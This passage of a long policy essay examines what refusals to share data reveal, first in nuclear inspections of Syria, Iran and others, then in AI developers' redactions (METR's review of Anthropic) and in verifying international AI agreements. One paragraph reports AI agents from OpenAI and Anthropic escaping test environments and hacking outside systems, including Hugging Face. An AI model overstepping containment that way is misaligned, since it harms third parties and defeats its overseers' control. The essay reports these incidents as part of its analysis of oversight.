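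The remaining evidence came after Assad fell in December 2024 and the new government promised unrestricted access. In July 2026 the government told the IAEA about a hidden store of nuclear material (Davenport, 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). Grossi said inspectors had to tear down walls to reach it (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods. Excavation at Dair Alzour uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor (Zappei, 2026, *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*). The agency also established that Syria had made the fuel at an undeclared plant.

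Grossi said the reactor had been almost finished and that the former authorities had very possibly set off explosions to hinder an investigation (Al-Monitor, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*, 2026). He also said the design was very efficient for producing weapons material, but that nobody could judge intentions. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board declared that Syria was no longer in non-compliance (Murphy, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*, 2026). In *Syria*, a British statement to the same meeting, Farrey (2026) noted that the origin of the material was still to be explained.

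Inspectors also visited two other places in August 2026 and found no nuclear material or equipment, which suggests that not every place linked to a hidden violation was part of it. Sample results were still to come.

The new government could admit the lies at little risk to itself because Assad's regime had told them. Something similar happened in Romania in 1992, when the government that had replaced Nicolae Ceaușescu invited the IAEA to examine a secret plutonium experiment from the 1980s. A successor government mostly avoids the cheater's dilemma and may gain from exposing the previous regime. Historians are therefore less likely to learn what was behind a refusal when the regime that made it stays in power.

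### Iran

Before 2025, Iran refused several requests that inspectors later managed to pursue. In 2003 the IAEA asked to take samples at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. Iran refused until August and renovated the building in the meantime, but the samples still contained enriched uranium. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas.

From 2012 until September 2015, Iran refused the IAEA access to a building at Parchin, a military base where the agency suspected past explosives tests related to nuclear weapons. Satellite pictures showed extensive alterations during that time. The IAEA reported in December 2015 that its evidence did not support Iran's account of the building, and that the changes had seriously undermined the agency's ability to verify what had happened there. It also concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant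 to a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003, and that some activities had continued until 2009.

In 2020 Iran kept inspectors out of two undeclared sites for seven months, and samples later taken at both contained processed uranium. In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that three undeclared locations, including one of those two, had been part of a structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s.

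In each case Iran was hiding something, mostly work that had already stopped. Like Iraq, it was protecting an account of its past. These episodes are a good reason to start with a high prior that Iran has failed to report something, but they are weaker evidence about whether it is now building a bomb.

The circumstances of the current refusal are also different. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In November, Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed amid "persistent, explicit, and public threats" from the American president, the Associated Press reported. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential. That worry has some basis after what happened in Iraq, but a government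 hiding its uranium would make the same complaint.

The IAEA is "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran declared the plant in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began. They still do not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material. The scheduled visit is some evidence that Iran was ready to show the plant as it then stood, but not of what Iran may have moved there since.

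Inspectors have also never visited a deep tunnel complex at Mount Kolang Gaz La. Iran said in 2020 that it would assemble centrifuges there, and outside analysts suspect it could also hold an enrichment plant or a store of uranium, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, September 26, 2025* (2025). As of December 2026, nobody outside Iran can say what either place contains, so this episode isn't evidence for or against any view of what a refusal reveals.

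### Violators that let inspectors in

Before 1991 Iraq cooperated with routine inspections. IAEA inspectors visited its declared reactors at Tuwaitha about twice a year and found all the material in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on uranium enrichment in other buildings of the same complex, which inspectors had no routine right to enter. After it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to make a bomb from the safeguarded reactor fuel. It still let inspectors check that fuel in November, before it had diverted any.

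Libya likewise accepted inspections at its declared research centre while it bought centrifuges and a bomb design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. It confessed in December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States. The IAEA then established that Libya had been failing to report nuclear material and activities since the 1980s. Neither country had to refuse an important request, because inspectors had not asked about the undeclared activities.

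A violator can safely accept a request that wouldn't reveal its violation, so acceptance should lower suspicion only when the request could have revealed one.

South Africa is an example of fuller disclosure, though it was less immediate than Rice's account implied. The country had dismantled its six nuclear weapons before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, but it kept silent about them for nearly two years. It declared its nuclear material that autumn without saying that the material had come from bombs. President F. W. de Klerk revealed this only in March 1993, after the government had destroyed many of the technical documents. The IAEA then investigated and reported later that year that it had found nothing to suggest the declaration was incomplete.

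Even a widely praised disclosure may be incomplete. Libya also declared its chemical weapons in 2004, but after Muammar Gaddafi was overthrown in 2011, the new government revealed more mustard agent and some chemical shells that he had not declared.

### What the count can bear

Nine of the ten episodes have an answer, but how many count as violations depends on the meaning of the word:

| What "violating" means | Episodes that qualify, out of nine |
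|---|---|
| The state was breaking some obligation to disarm or report | 9 |
| The suspicion behind the request was right | 6, and probably Parchin |
| The state was then working on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | 2 fairly clearly, and 3 arguably |

The first row includes Iraq in 1998–2003, because of its missiles, and North Korea at the time of Kumchang-ri, because it had never corrected its plutonium declaration. The last row has two clear cases, North Korea in 1993 and Iran in 2003. Iraq in the early 1990s, North Korea in 1998–99 and Syria, which had lost its reactor but kept the fuel, are arguable cases.

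This record therefore supports both the claim that refusing states are always guilty and the claim that they usually aren't building weapons. Governments sometimes blur the difference on purpose. *Deterring Safeguards Violations* (Acton, 2009) proposed that states agree to assume that the most serious deliberate breaches of inspection agreements also break the ban on making nuclear weapons. Such a rule might deter cheating, but it would replace the count in the last row with an assumption.

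The middle row, with Parchin included, gives seven out of nine cases, or 78%. Even if these were a random sample, nine cases would only narrow the true share to between 40% and 97%. The cases are also not independent, because Iran accounts for three of the seven. Without Iran, the count is four out of six.

A bigger difficulty is that inspectors rarely make pointed requests without prior evidence. They had contradictory samples from North Korea and uranium particles from Dair Alzour before either country refused. The 78% is a posterior probability, and it shows how much the refusals added only if the prior is known:

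| Suspicion before the refusal | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 78% |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 50% | 3.5 |
| 70% | 1.5 |
| 78% | 1 |

The refusals were strong evidence of a violation if inspectors were only 20% sure of one when they asked, but added very little if inspectors were already 70% sure. The historical record is consistent with both possibilities, so it cannot show whether silence is a sign of a violation or whether innocent parties often stay silent too.

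The record may also make refusing states look guiltier than they are, because violations are easier to prove than innocence. A hidden reactor leaves concrete, fuel and uranium particles, but it is hard to establish that a state had nothing to hide, and in Iraq it took an invasion to do so. Disputes that end in a compromise, such as Brazil's over its centrifuges at Resende, also tend to be left off lists like this one. Adding Resende as a refusal with no diversion found would lower the middle count to seven out of ten. On the other hand, a violator may have hidden its work so well that people now remember its refusal as innocent. Koch and colleagues concede that their sample may be skewed, because all four of their cases involve violations.

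The table lists no compliant states that agreed to a similarly pointed request. The IAEA makes more than a hundred short-notice visits a year under the Additional Protocol, and the great majority pass without dispute. But most are routine and threaten few secrets, so they can't show how a compliant state would respond to a request like the one Syria faced.

A useful dataset would be built from inspection requests rather than from known scandals. The record of offers, answers and later findings that would test milder checks could also be used here, with two additions. Before each non-routine request, the inspectorate would record how likely it thought a violation was. Years later, independent reviewers would sort the findings into old programmes, current programmes and failures to report. The IAEA treats much of this information as confidential, but it could release the totals without naming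 states.

Narrowing the dispute would not take many cases. If violators refuse 90% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 14 means that compliant states refuse about 6% of pointed requests, and a ratio of 1.5 means that they refuse 60%. Among twenty such requests to states that later proved compliant, the expected number of refusals is about one if the ratio is 14 and twelve if it is 1.5.

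## When AI developers withhold data needed for verification

An AI developer that declines to share data usually has something legitimate to protect. Training records show how it built a model, computing logs show how much hardware each stage used, test results show how far ahead of its rivals it is, and access to the model lets outsiders probe it directly. A regulator or outside evaluator may need any of these to check whether the developer is keeping its safety commitments.

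A violating company here is one that has broken a safety rule or its own published commitments, or has misled the public about its models. Such a violation is harder to identify than hidden plutonium. According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about safety that anyone can cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. The unraveling argument assumes that a compliant party can clear itself by disclosing its information. But experts may still disagree about what a developer's secrets show after it discloses them, and this possibility gives the developer less reason to disclose.

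### What disclosure costs a developer

The most obvious harm from disclosure is that rivals could copy the company's methods. Compliance does not reduce this harm, and a compliant company may lose more than a violator if its methods are better.

A developer with nothing to hide may also withhold data for security reasons. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its safety information could be useful to malicious actors. Sharing it only with an evaluator reduces the danger but does not remove it. In August, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained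 nothing sensitive in either incident, but called both near misses.

Legal liability falls on compliant companies as well as violators, though more heavily on violators. A list of training data may help copyright owners sue even if a court later finds the copying lawful. Bertomeu and colleagues point out that litigation can also make silence costly, so liability can push a company toward either disclosing or withholding.

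Fear of embarrassment is the least sympathetic reason to withhold data, but compliant companies can have it too, because internal data can look worse than it is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff, voting with emoji in informal polls, said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but a company could reasonably fear that a newspaper would treat it as solid.

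| Part of the cost | Does a compliant company bear it? | Does a confidential review reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Methods that rivals could copy | Yes, in full | Mostly |
| Security | Yes, in full | Partly, since attackers may target the reviewer |
| Legal liability | Often, but less than a violator | Hardly, if the reviewer is a regulator |
| Embarrassment | Sometimes | Mostly, unless the reviewer publishes |

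A company that cites rivals or security has a much weaker excuse for refusing a confidential review than for declining to publish the same data.

### Why innocent and guilty companies withhold the same items

Companies with valuable methods and companies with something to hide will probably withhold the same records, an outcome called partial pooling. How much a verifier can learn then depends on which records are missing.

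Suppose that 200 of 1,000 developers are in violation and withhold whatever they can. Half of the 800 compliant developers also withhold their training records, because their methods are worth copying. A developer that withholds those records then has a 33% chance of being in violation. Now suppose the verifier asks only whether the model passed a safety test, which reveals almost nothing about how the developer trained it, and only 40 compliant developers decline to answer. A developer that declines then has an 83% chance of being in violation.

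Real requests are rarely easy to sort, because the same data can be both relevant to safety and commercially sensitive. An unreleased model's score on a dangerous-capabilities test may be relevant to safety, but rivals could also learn from it how much progress is possible. Computing logs could reveal both a breach of a limit on training and how the model was made.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

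From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access to its internal data so that METR could judge how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR received test scores for unreleased models, measurements from several stages of training and figures on computing power, and it interviewed staff. AI that speeds up AI research is a safety concern because the improvement could compound faster than people can understand or control it.

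METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff did not all agree, and said they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa reports that the rate of improvement on a composite of many benchmarks had risen 1.9-fold, but that other assumptions about how hard the tasks were gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI, with considerable uncertainty.

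Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's findings, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it told METR that it wanted to take out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In return, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, although some items were hard to describe without revealing them.

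The redactions by themselves are weak evidence that Anthropic is hiding something worse. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions, including that the company's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). A company redacting mainly to hide bad news would have wanted that sentence removed. If Anthropic's explanation is honest, the redactions slightly support METR's conclusion that Anthropic has found ways to go faster, because a company with nothing worth copying would have had less reason to redact.

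A developer's claim that it must keep data secret proves little by itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that its unpublished case for rapid acceleration is stronger than the published one. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration. That analysis is very important for judging the danger, but a rival could also use it to decide where to invest.

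### What the evaluator can vouch for

METR saw redacted material that its readers cannot see, so its verdict can replace some of the missing evidence. METR can vouch that the material exists, that its own conclusions fit the material, and that it has described the important redactions.

METR cannot vouch for material it never received. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR also cannot make ambiguous evidence clear. It says that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure which was right. Publishing everything would let outsiders join the debate over how to interpret the evidence, but would not necessarily settle it.

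An invented example shows how much an evaluator can add. Suppose 200 of 1,000 developers are hiding a serious problem. In an outside review, 180 of those 200 redact most of the evidence, and so do 600 of the other 800. The evaluator sees everything, reports a problem in 80% of the cases that have one, and wrongly reports one in 10% of the cases that don't. The last column shows the results if readers think there is a one-in-four chance that the evaluator is too close to the company to report any problem.

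| What a reader knows | Chance of a serious problem, trusted evaluator | Chance of a serious problem, doubted evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| The company redacted most of the evidence | 23% | 23% |
| It redacted, and the evaluator reports no problem | 6% | 11% |
| It redacted, and the evaluator reports a problem | 71% | 71% |

The redactions raise the probability by only three percentage points, while the verdict changes it much more. Doubts about the evaluator's independence make a reassuring verdict weaker evidence, but they don't weaken a critical one, because an evaluator that always sided with the company would never have issued it.

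There are serious doubts about whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is not meaningfully independent, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

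In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reader who shares Gyges's doubts should discount the first finding more than the second.

Even the second finding may have partly served Anthropic's interests. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, partly because AI was helping to build its successors, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Evidence of rapid progress could support his argument and also attract investors. Since a finding that embarrasses a company can also benefit it, readers have to consider what the company wanted its audience to believe.

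### The wording of the August report

Anthropic's August report gives a better reason for suspicion than the November redactions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

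In Anthropic's defence, the public sentence matched its best estimate. But the threshold mattered, and admitting that the company might have crossed it would have given rivals no method to copy. Trade secrecy therefore explains this omission much less well than it explains the redaction of training data. Anthropic may simply have preferred a short statement to a hedged one. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it had based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

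METR had earlier found a different kind of gap in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. The report contained no redactions that the company asked METR to comment on, but it relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that readers could see only in summary, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains. METR (2026) did not think that the report adequately supported its conclusion, and considered the survey little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. Readers would have had no blacked-out passages to make them suspicious, and a verifier that counted only visible redactions would have missed the problem.

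An evaluator can also establish that a redaction is harmless. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, the published version left out details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Lucas Sato of METR listed these omissions publicly and said that none of them affected METR's conclusions. In the Anthropic assessment, METR could say only what kind of evidence was missing and that it had mattered.

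### Parliament asks for the full report

On 27 November the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company could not provide the unredacted report because the material was commercially very sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, calling this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess."

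The committee's chair replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

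This applies the less intrusive option from the earlier discussion of menus to a company. If the committee can keep the copy confidential, Anthropic can no longer say that sharing it would hand its methods to rivals. It could still worry about similar requests from other legislatures, and about leaks, since the committee's members and staff are not used to guarding industrial secrets. A reading room where members could look at the report without taking a copy would address some of these concerns. If Anthropic refused a request with such safeguards, the refusal would be stronger evidence that it had a reason other than protecting its methods from rivals, such as embarrassment or fear of setting a precedent.

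Anthropic's reason is also more closely tied to safety than Byrne's criticism implies. If rapid AI progress is dangerous, publishing methods that speed up every developer could make the world less safe. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, similarly argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster, though he admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But this argument does not apply to sharing a well-guarded confidential copy, and it is convenient for a company that also profits from its lead.

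Cotra's objection applies whatever Anthropic's motives. If the evidence stays secret, other researchers cannot criticise the methods or agree on what a safety standard should require, so the public has to trust a few evaluators. METR itself said the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment at all, and supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Companies may stop volunteering for reviews if governments penalise them for the redactions.

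### How withholding varies between companies

Academic researchers compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. The average score in the 2025 edition was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier, although the researchers had also revised their questions. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, how people used their models, and the effects of that use.

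Companies that don't disclose their training data and computing power may be protecting trade secrets, and with training data they may also fear copyright suits. Trade secrecy is a weaker explanation for silence about a model's effects on its users, since a rival learns little about training from a count of harms. But some companies may never have measured those effects and so have nothing to withhold. IBM's high score is also ambiguous, because the company sells to businesses that want documentation and has fewer leading-edge methods to protect.

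The index cannot show whether companies with poor safety results disclose less, because it measures only disclosure. Researchers could test this by listing the results each company left out of its safety reports, running the same tests on the released models, and checking whether the missing results were worse than the published ones. If they were about the same, trade secrecy or neglect would better explain the omissions.

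Ranking companies by redactions would also make the most closed ones look the most open. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all worked with METR on pilot risk assessments, but a company that never lets an evaluator in has no redactions to count.

### What the law charges for silence

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and restrict their sale. If a developer fails to answer, gives misleading information or denies access to the model, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets.

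Both features should make a refusal more informative, because disclosure is less damaging when the data stays confidential and a company that stays silent risks a fine. The maximum fine is the same for breaking the Act's main duties for these models, so a violator may not save money by refusing to answer. However, companies may expect fines far below the maximum, and a violator might still prefer a fine to restrictions on selling its model.

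In July, several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the limits of a test and hacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face, according to the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Anthropic has also disclosed that agents got out of a test environment and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

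Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research and so does not cover this kind of testing. A compliant company might dispute the Commission's authority on that ground and refuse to answer, to avoid setting a precedent. Such a refusal would therefore be weaker evidence of noncompliance than one made after a court had settled the question.

American states set much lower fines for withholding information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. A training method could easily be worth more than that to its owner. The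 fine gives such a company little extra reason to disclose, and damage to its reputation probably matters more.

An Illinois law partly addresses Gyges's complaint that a company can send its evaluator away. The law takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. An evaluator that works by invitation can lose its access after a critical report, but a company that shuts out every auditor will be openly breaking the law.

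California's law also lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Because an investigator could later read that text, redaction is riskier for a developer hiding a failed safety test than for one protecting a real training method.

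## What a refusal would show under an AI agreement between states

Governments have even more to protect than AI companies do, because one data centre may train commercial models, analyse intelligence and run military software. No treaty yet limits AI development, but several groups have worked out how inspectors could check compliance with one.

Most proposals focus on computing power, because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, write that inspectors have to confirm both that a country used its declared chips as it says it did and that it has no undeclared ones. The evidence could come from security features inside the chips, devices that tap the cables between them, sensors that measure power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews and espionage.

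One detailed scheme is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, a contributor, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two governments would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centres that each side could audit. New chips would go there too.

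### What a compliant state would give away

| Request | What it shows about compliance | What else it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Whether the country has declared its chips | How much computing it could mobilise |
| Data centre visits | Whether the chips are where the country says | Bottlenecks, and which sites do secret work |
| Records of training runs | Whether declared work accounts for the chips' time | Training methods and the pace of experiments |
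| Code or model access | What a model can do and how its developer trained it | The model itself |

A chip count at a known site reveals little. Epoch AI already publishes estimates for Chinese sites in *AI data centers updates*, based on satellite images, permits and company disclosures. On 6 November 2026 it cut its figure for one type of chip at Huawei's Horinger site from 118,000 to 104,700. A count would correct errors of that size, but a state could hardly call the number a vital secret. Refusing a count at a commercial site would therefore be fairly strong evidence that something was wrong. Refusing one at a secret military site would be weaker evidence, because the count would reveal that the site exists.

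Visits expose more, because inspectors who came to count chips and install cameras would also see how the site is guarded and where its power and cooling are weakest.

Inspectors would use a country's records for "compute accounting", which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes. The country lists what its chips did, inspectors re-run a sample of that work, and the country then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a banned training run. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours a month, and a banned run would take 2 million. If the country accounts for 6.9 million, the remaining 300,000 are too few. If it withholds the records for 2.5 million of those hours because they were spent on intelligence work, 2.8 million are unexplained and inspectors can no longer rule out a violation. The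 refusal has this effect even if everyone believes the country's reason for it.

Scher and Thiergart suggest an alternative that might suit the intelligence work, in which inspectors limit how much data flows in and out of each group of, say, 128 chips. The chips could still answer queries but could not efficiently join a large training run, and inspectors would not need to see any code. A state that refused both the records and the limit would have a much weaker excuse.

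Access to code and models is the most dangerous thing for a state to grant. Unlike a missile, a model can be copied during an inspection, and anyone who copies its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, has the model. Most compliant states would probably refuse unrestricted access, so a refusal would reveal very little about compliance.

Plan A would reduce this problem by eliminating many of the secrets. After an initial pause, companies would have to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, according to the blogger hardlyworking1 in *Executive summary*. A country that had accepted those terms could not later cite trade secrecy, though it could still cite military secrecy. The leading country would lose most by accepting them, so its refusal to join would be stronger evidence of its lead than of any plan to cheat.

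Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could presume that an uncooperative state was violating it, or make the lack of cooperation a breach in itself. The presumption would be much better suited to chip counts at commercial sites than to model access.

### Where the comparison with weapons fails

Coe and Vaynman argue that the access needed to check compliance can also help an adversary. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, applies this theory to a hypothetical US–Chinese agreement to declare every AI training run above a certain size. A monitor could learn from the checks how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and how its best laboratory works.

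Daley expects the difficulties to make one another worse. A country that fears espionage restricts the data it provides, which leaves its compliance in doubt. Opponents of the agreement in the other country cite that doubt and demand more access, which makes the first country more afraid of espionage. Requests and refusals could multiply in this way without anyone breaking the agreement, so a growing number of refusals would be poor evidence of a violation.

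Better technology does not necessarily make disclosure safer. AI can find patterns in harmless-looking data, such as the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and a rival can store the data until it has better tools. A compliant state therefore has to consider what both current and future systems could infer from a disclosure.

Governments would also have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. The Soviet refusal of the other four inspections was therefore weak evidence of a plan to cheat. Opponents of an AI agreement could similarly make a demand designed to block the deal and present it as an engineering requirement.

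AI differs from nuclear weapons in what each side expects to gain from a race. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other. If a lead in AI could become permanent, the leader would have little reason to give its rival any warning. It might refuse monitoring to protect that lead, even if it was following the rules.

Inspectors' measurements are also less closely tied to the danger. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts nuclear inspections, which rely on physical measurements that experts can check independently, with AI, where no equivalent test can detect harmful behaviour in advance. Computing power is only a proxy for that danger, so if training becomes more efficient, a country could stay below the agreed limit, admit every inspector and still build a model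 that the limit was meant to prevent. Consent to inspection would then be less reassuring than it is for warheads.

### How the time to respond shrinks

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that both pause the development of more capable AI, one of them six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumed, it would advance through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, which would supply 81% of its initial progress. It would have less to pick up as the gap closed, so it would need 12 months to catch the paused leader.

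Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months and research capacity every year. A secret project that starts later begins with more chips, so it needs less time to close the same gap in capability. The leader has to discover the project and respond within that time.

Gan values mutual restraint at 2.5 for each country, a successful secret advance at 3.2 and an open race at 1. If the leader discovers the advance in time, it restarts its own programme and the race begins. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if the chance of timely detection, p, is high enough:

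1 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) ≤ 2.5, so p ≥ 32%

Suppose monitoring uncovers a secret advance at an average rate of m per month, and the leader has w months to respond. The chance of timely detection is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32% when m is about 0.383 ÷ w, so halving the time to respond doubles the monitoring needed. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, and restraint is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept an m above 0.0556. At that rate, the leader needs at least 6.89 months to respond for the chance of timely detection to reach 32%.

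The last column below adds the share of the response time that a two-month refusal would use up.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of restraint after paying for monitoring | Time lost to a two-month refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | 17% |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | 23% |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | 28% |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | 35% |

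Cooperation can be sustained until month 18.9. By month 24, the necessary monitoring would leave each country with a payoff of 0.70, less than the 1 it expects from a race. Even a country that had always kept the agreement would then refuse the monitoring, so a refusal would not be evidence of a violation.

A delay of a given length does more harm later in the pause, whatever its motive. The other country can't tell at the time whether the refusal is hiding progress on a secret project, so it has to allow for that possibility. If a violator could keep inspectors from learning anything during the first two months of a secret advance, the effect would be the same as a two-month delay in responding. In Gan's example, cooperation could then be sustained only until month 10.9. A one-month delay would move the end of cooperation up to month 14.8.

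This does not make a late refusal stronger evidence of guilt, because although a violator gains more from a delay at month 24 than at the start, a compliant country may also have more to protect by then. The other country can still have good reason to respond at a lower probability of violation, because waiting for better evidence uses up a larger share of its remaining response time. An agreement could allow for this by shortening the deadline for answering requests as the agreement goes on. To keep the loss at one-sixth of the remaining response time, the deadline would have to fall from two months at the start to about six weeks at month 12 and four weeks at month 24.

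These dates depend on values Gan chose for illustration. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months and the agreement could not start at all. The example also assumes that overtaking the leader temporarily is valuable in itself. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the beginning overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level first after its scheduled restart. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* is more pessimistic about timing, warning that even a few days could be too long to detect a violation because AI might improve itself extremely quickly in the meantime.

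Gan's monitoring costs cover resources such as staff and equipment but not the harm from revealing secrets, which could matter more than the equipment. If that harm doubled the cost of each unit of monitoring, cooperation would be impossible from the start. If better technology halved the total cost, cooperation could be sustained until month 31.8 of the 36-month pause, after which the scheduled restart would come before a cheater could catch up.

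### Checks that reveal only compliance

Daley calls for "filterability", meaning that inspectors can separate evidence of compliance from everything else and the inspected country can verify what they collected. Such checks would remove an innocent reason to refuse and so make a refusal more telling, as the less intrusive options for warheads and centrifuges do.

Power sensors, the simplest option, show how hard the chips are working without revealing the code. But different kinds of work can draw similar amounts of power, so a country could hide some computing by describing it falsely. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that further checks, such as re-running declared work on the verifier's own hardware, can reduce how much computing a country could hide this way.

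A more complete system would record the data entering and leaving a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on the cables that turn this traffic into hashes, short codes that act as fingerprints. The verifier receives only the hashes, but it can later pick some at random and require the country to feed the original data into a secure facility. The facility checks the data against the hashes and tests whether the work followed the rules.

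Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* places this facility inside the inspected country's data centre and lets only results in an agreed form leave it. If the country cannot produce the data, or the data does not match its hash, the country fails the challenge outright. It could not claim that the data had never existed, because the verifier would already hold the hash. If re-running the work merely gives a different answer, the cause could be a technical fault, so the two sides would investigate.

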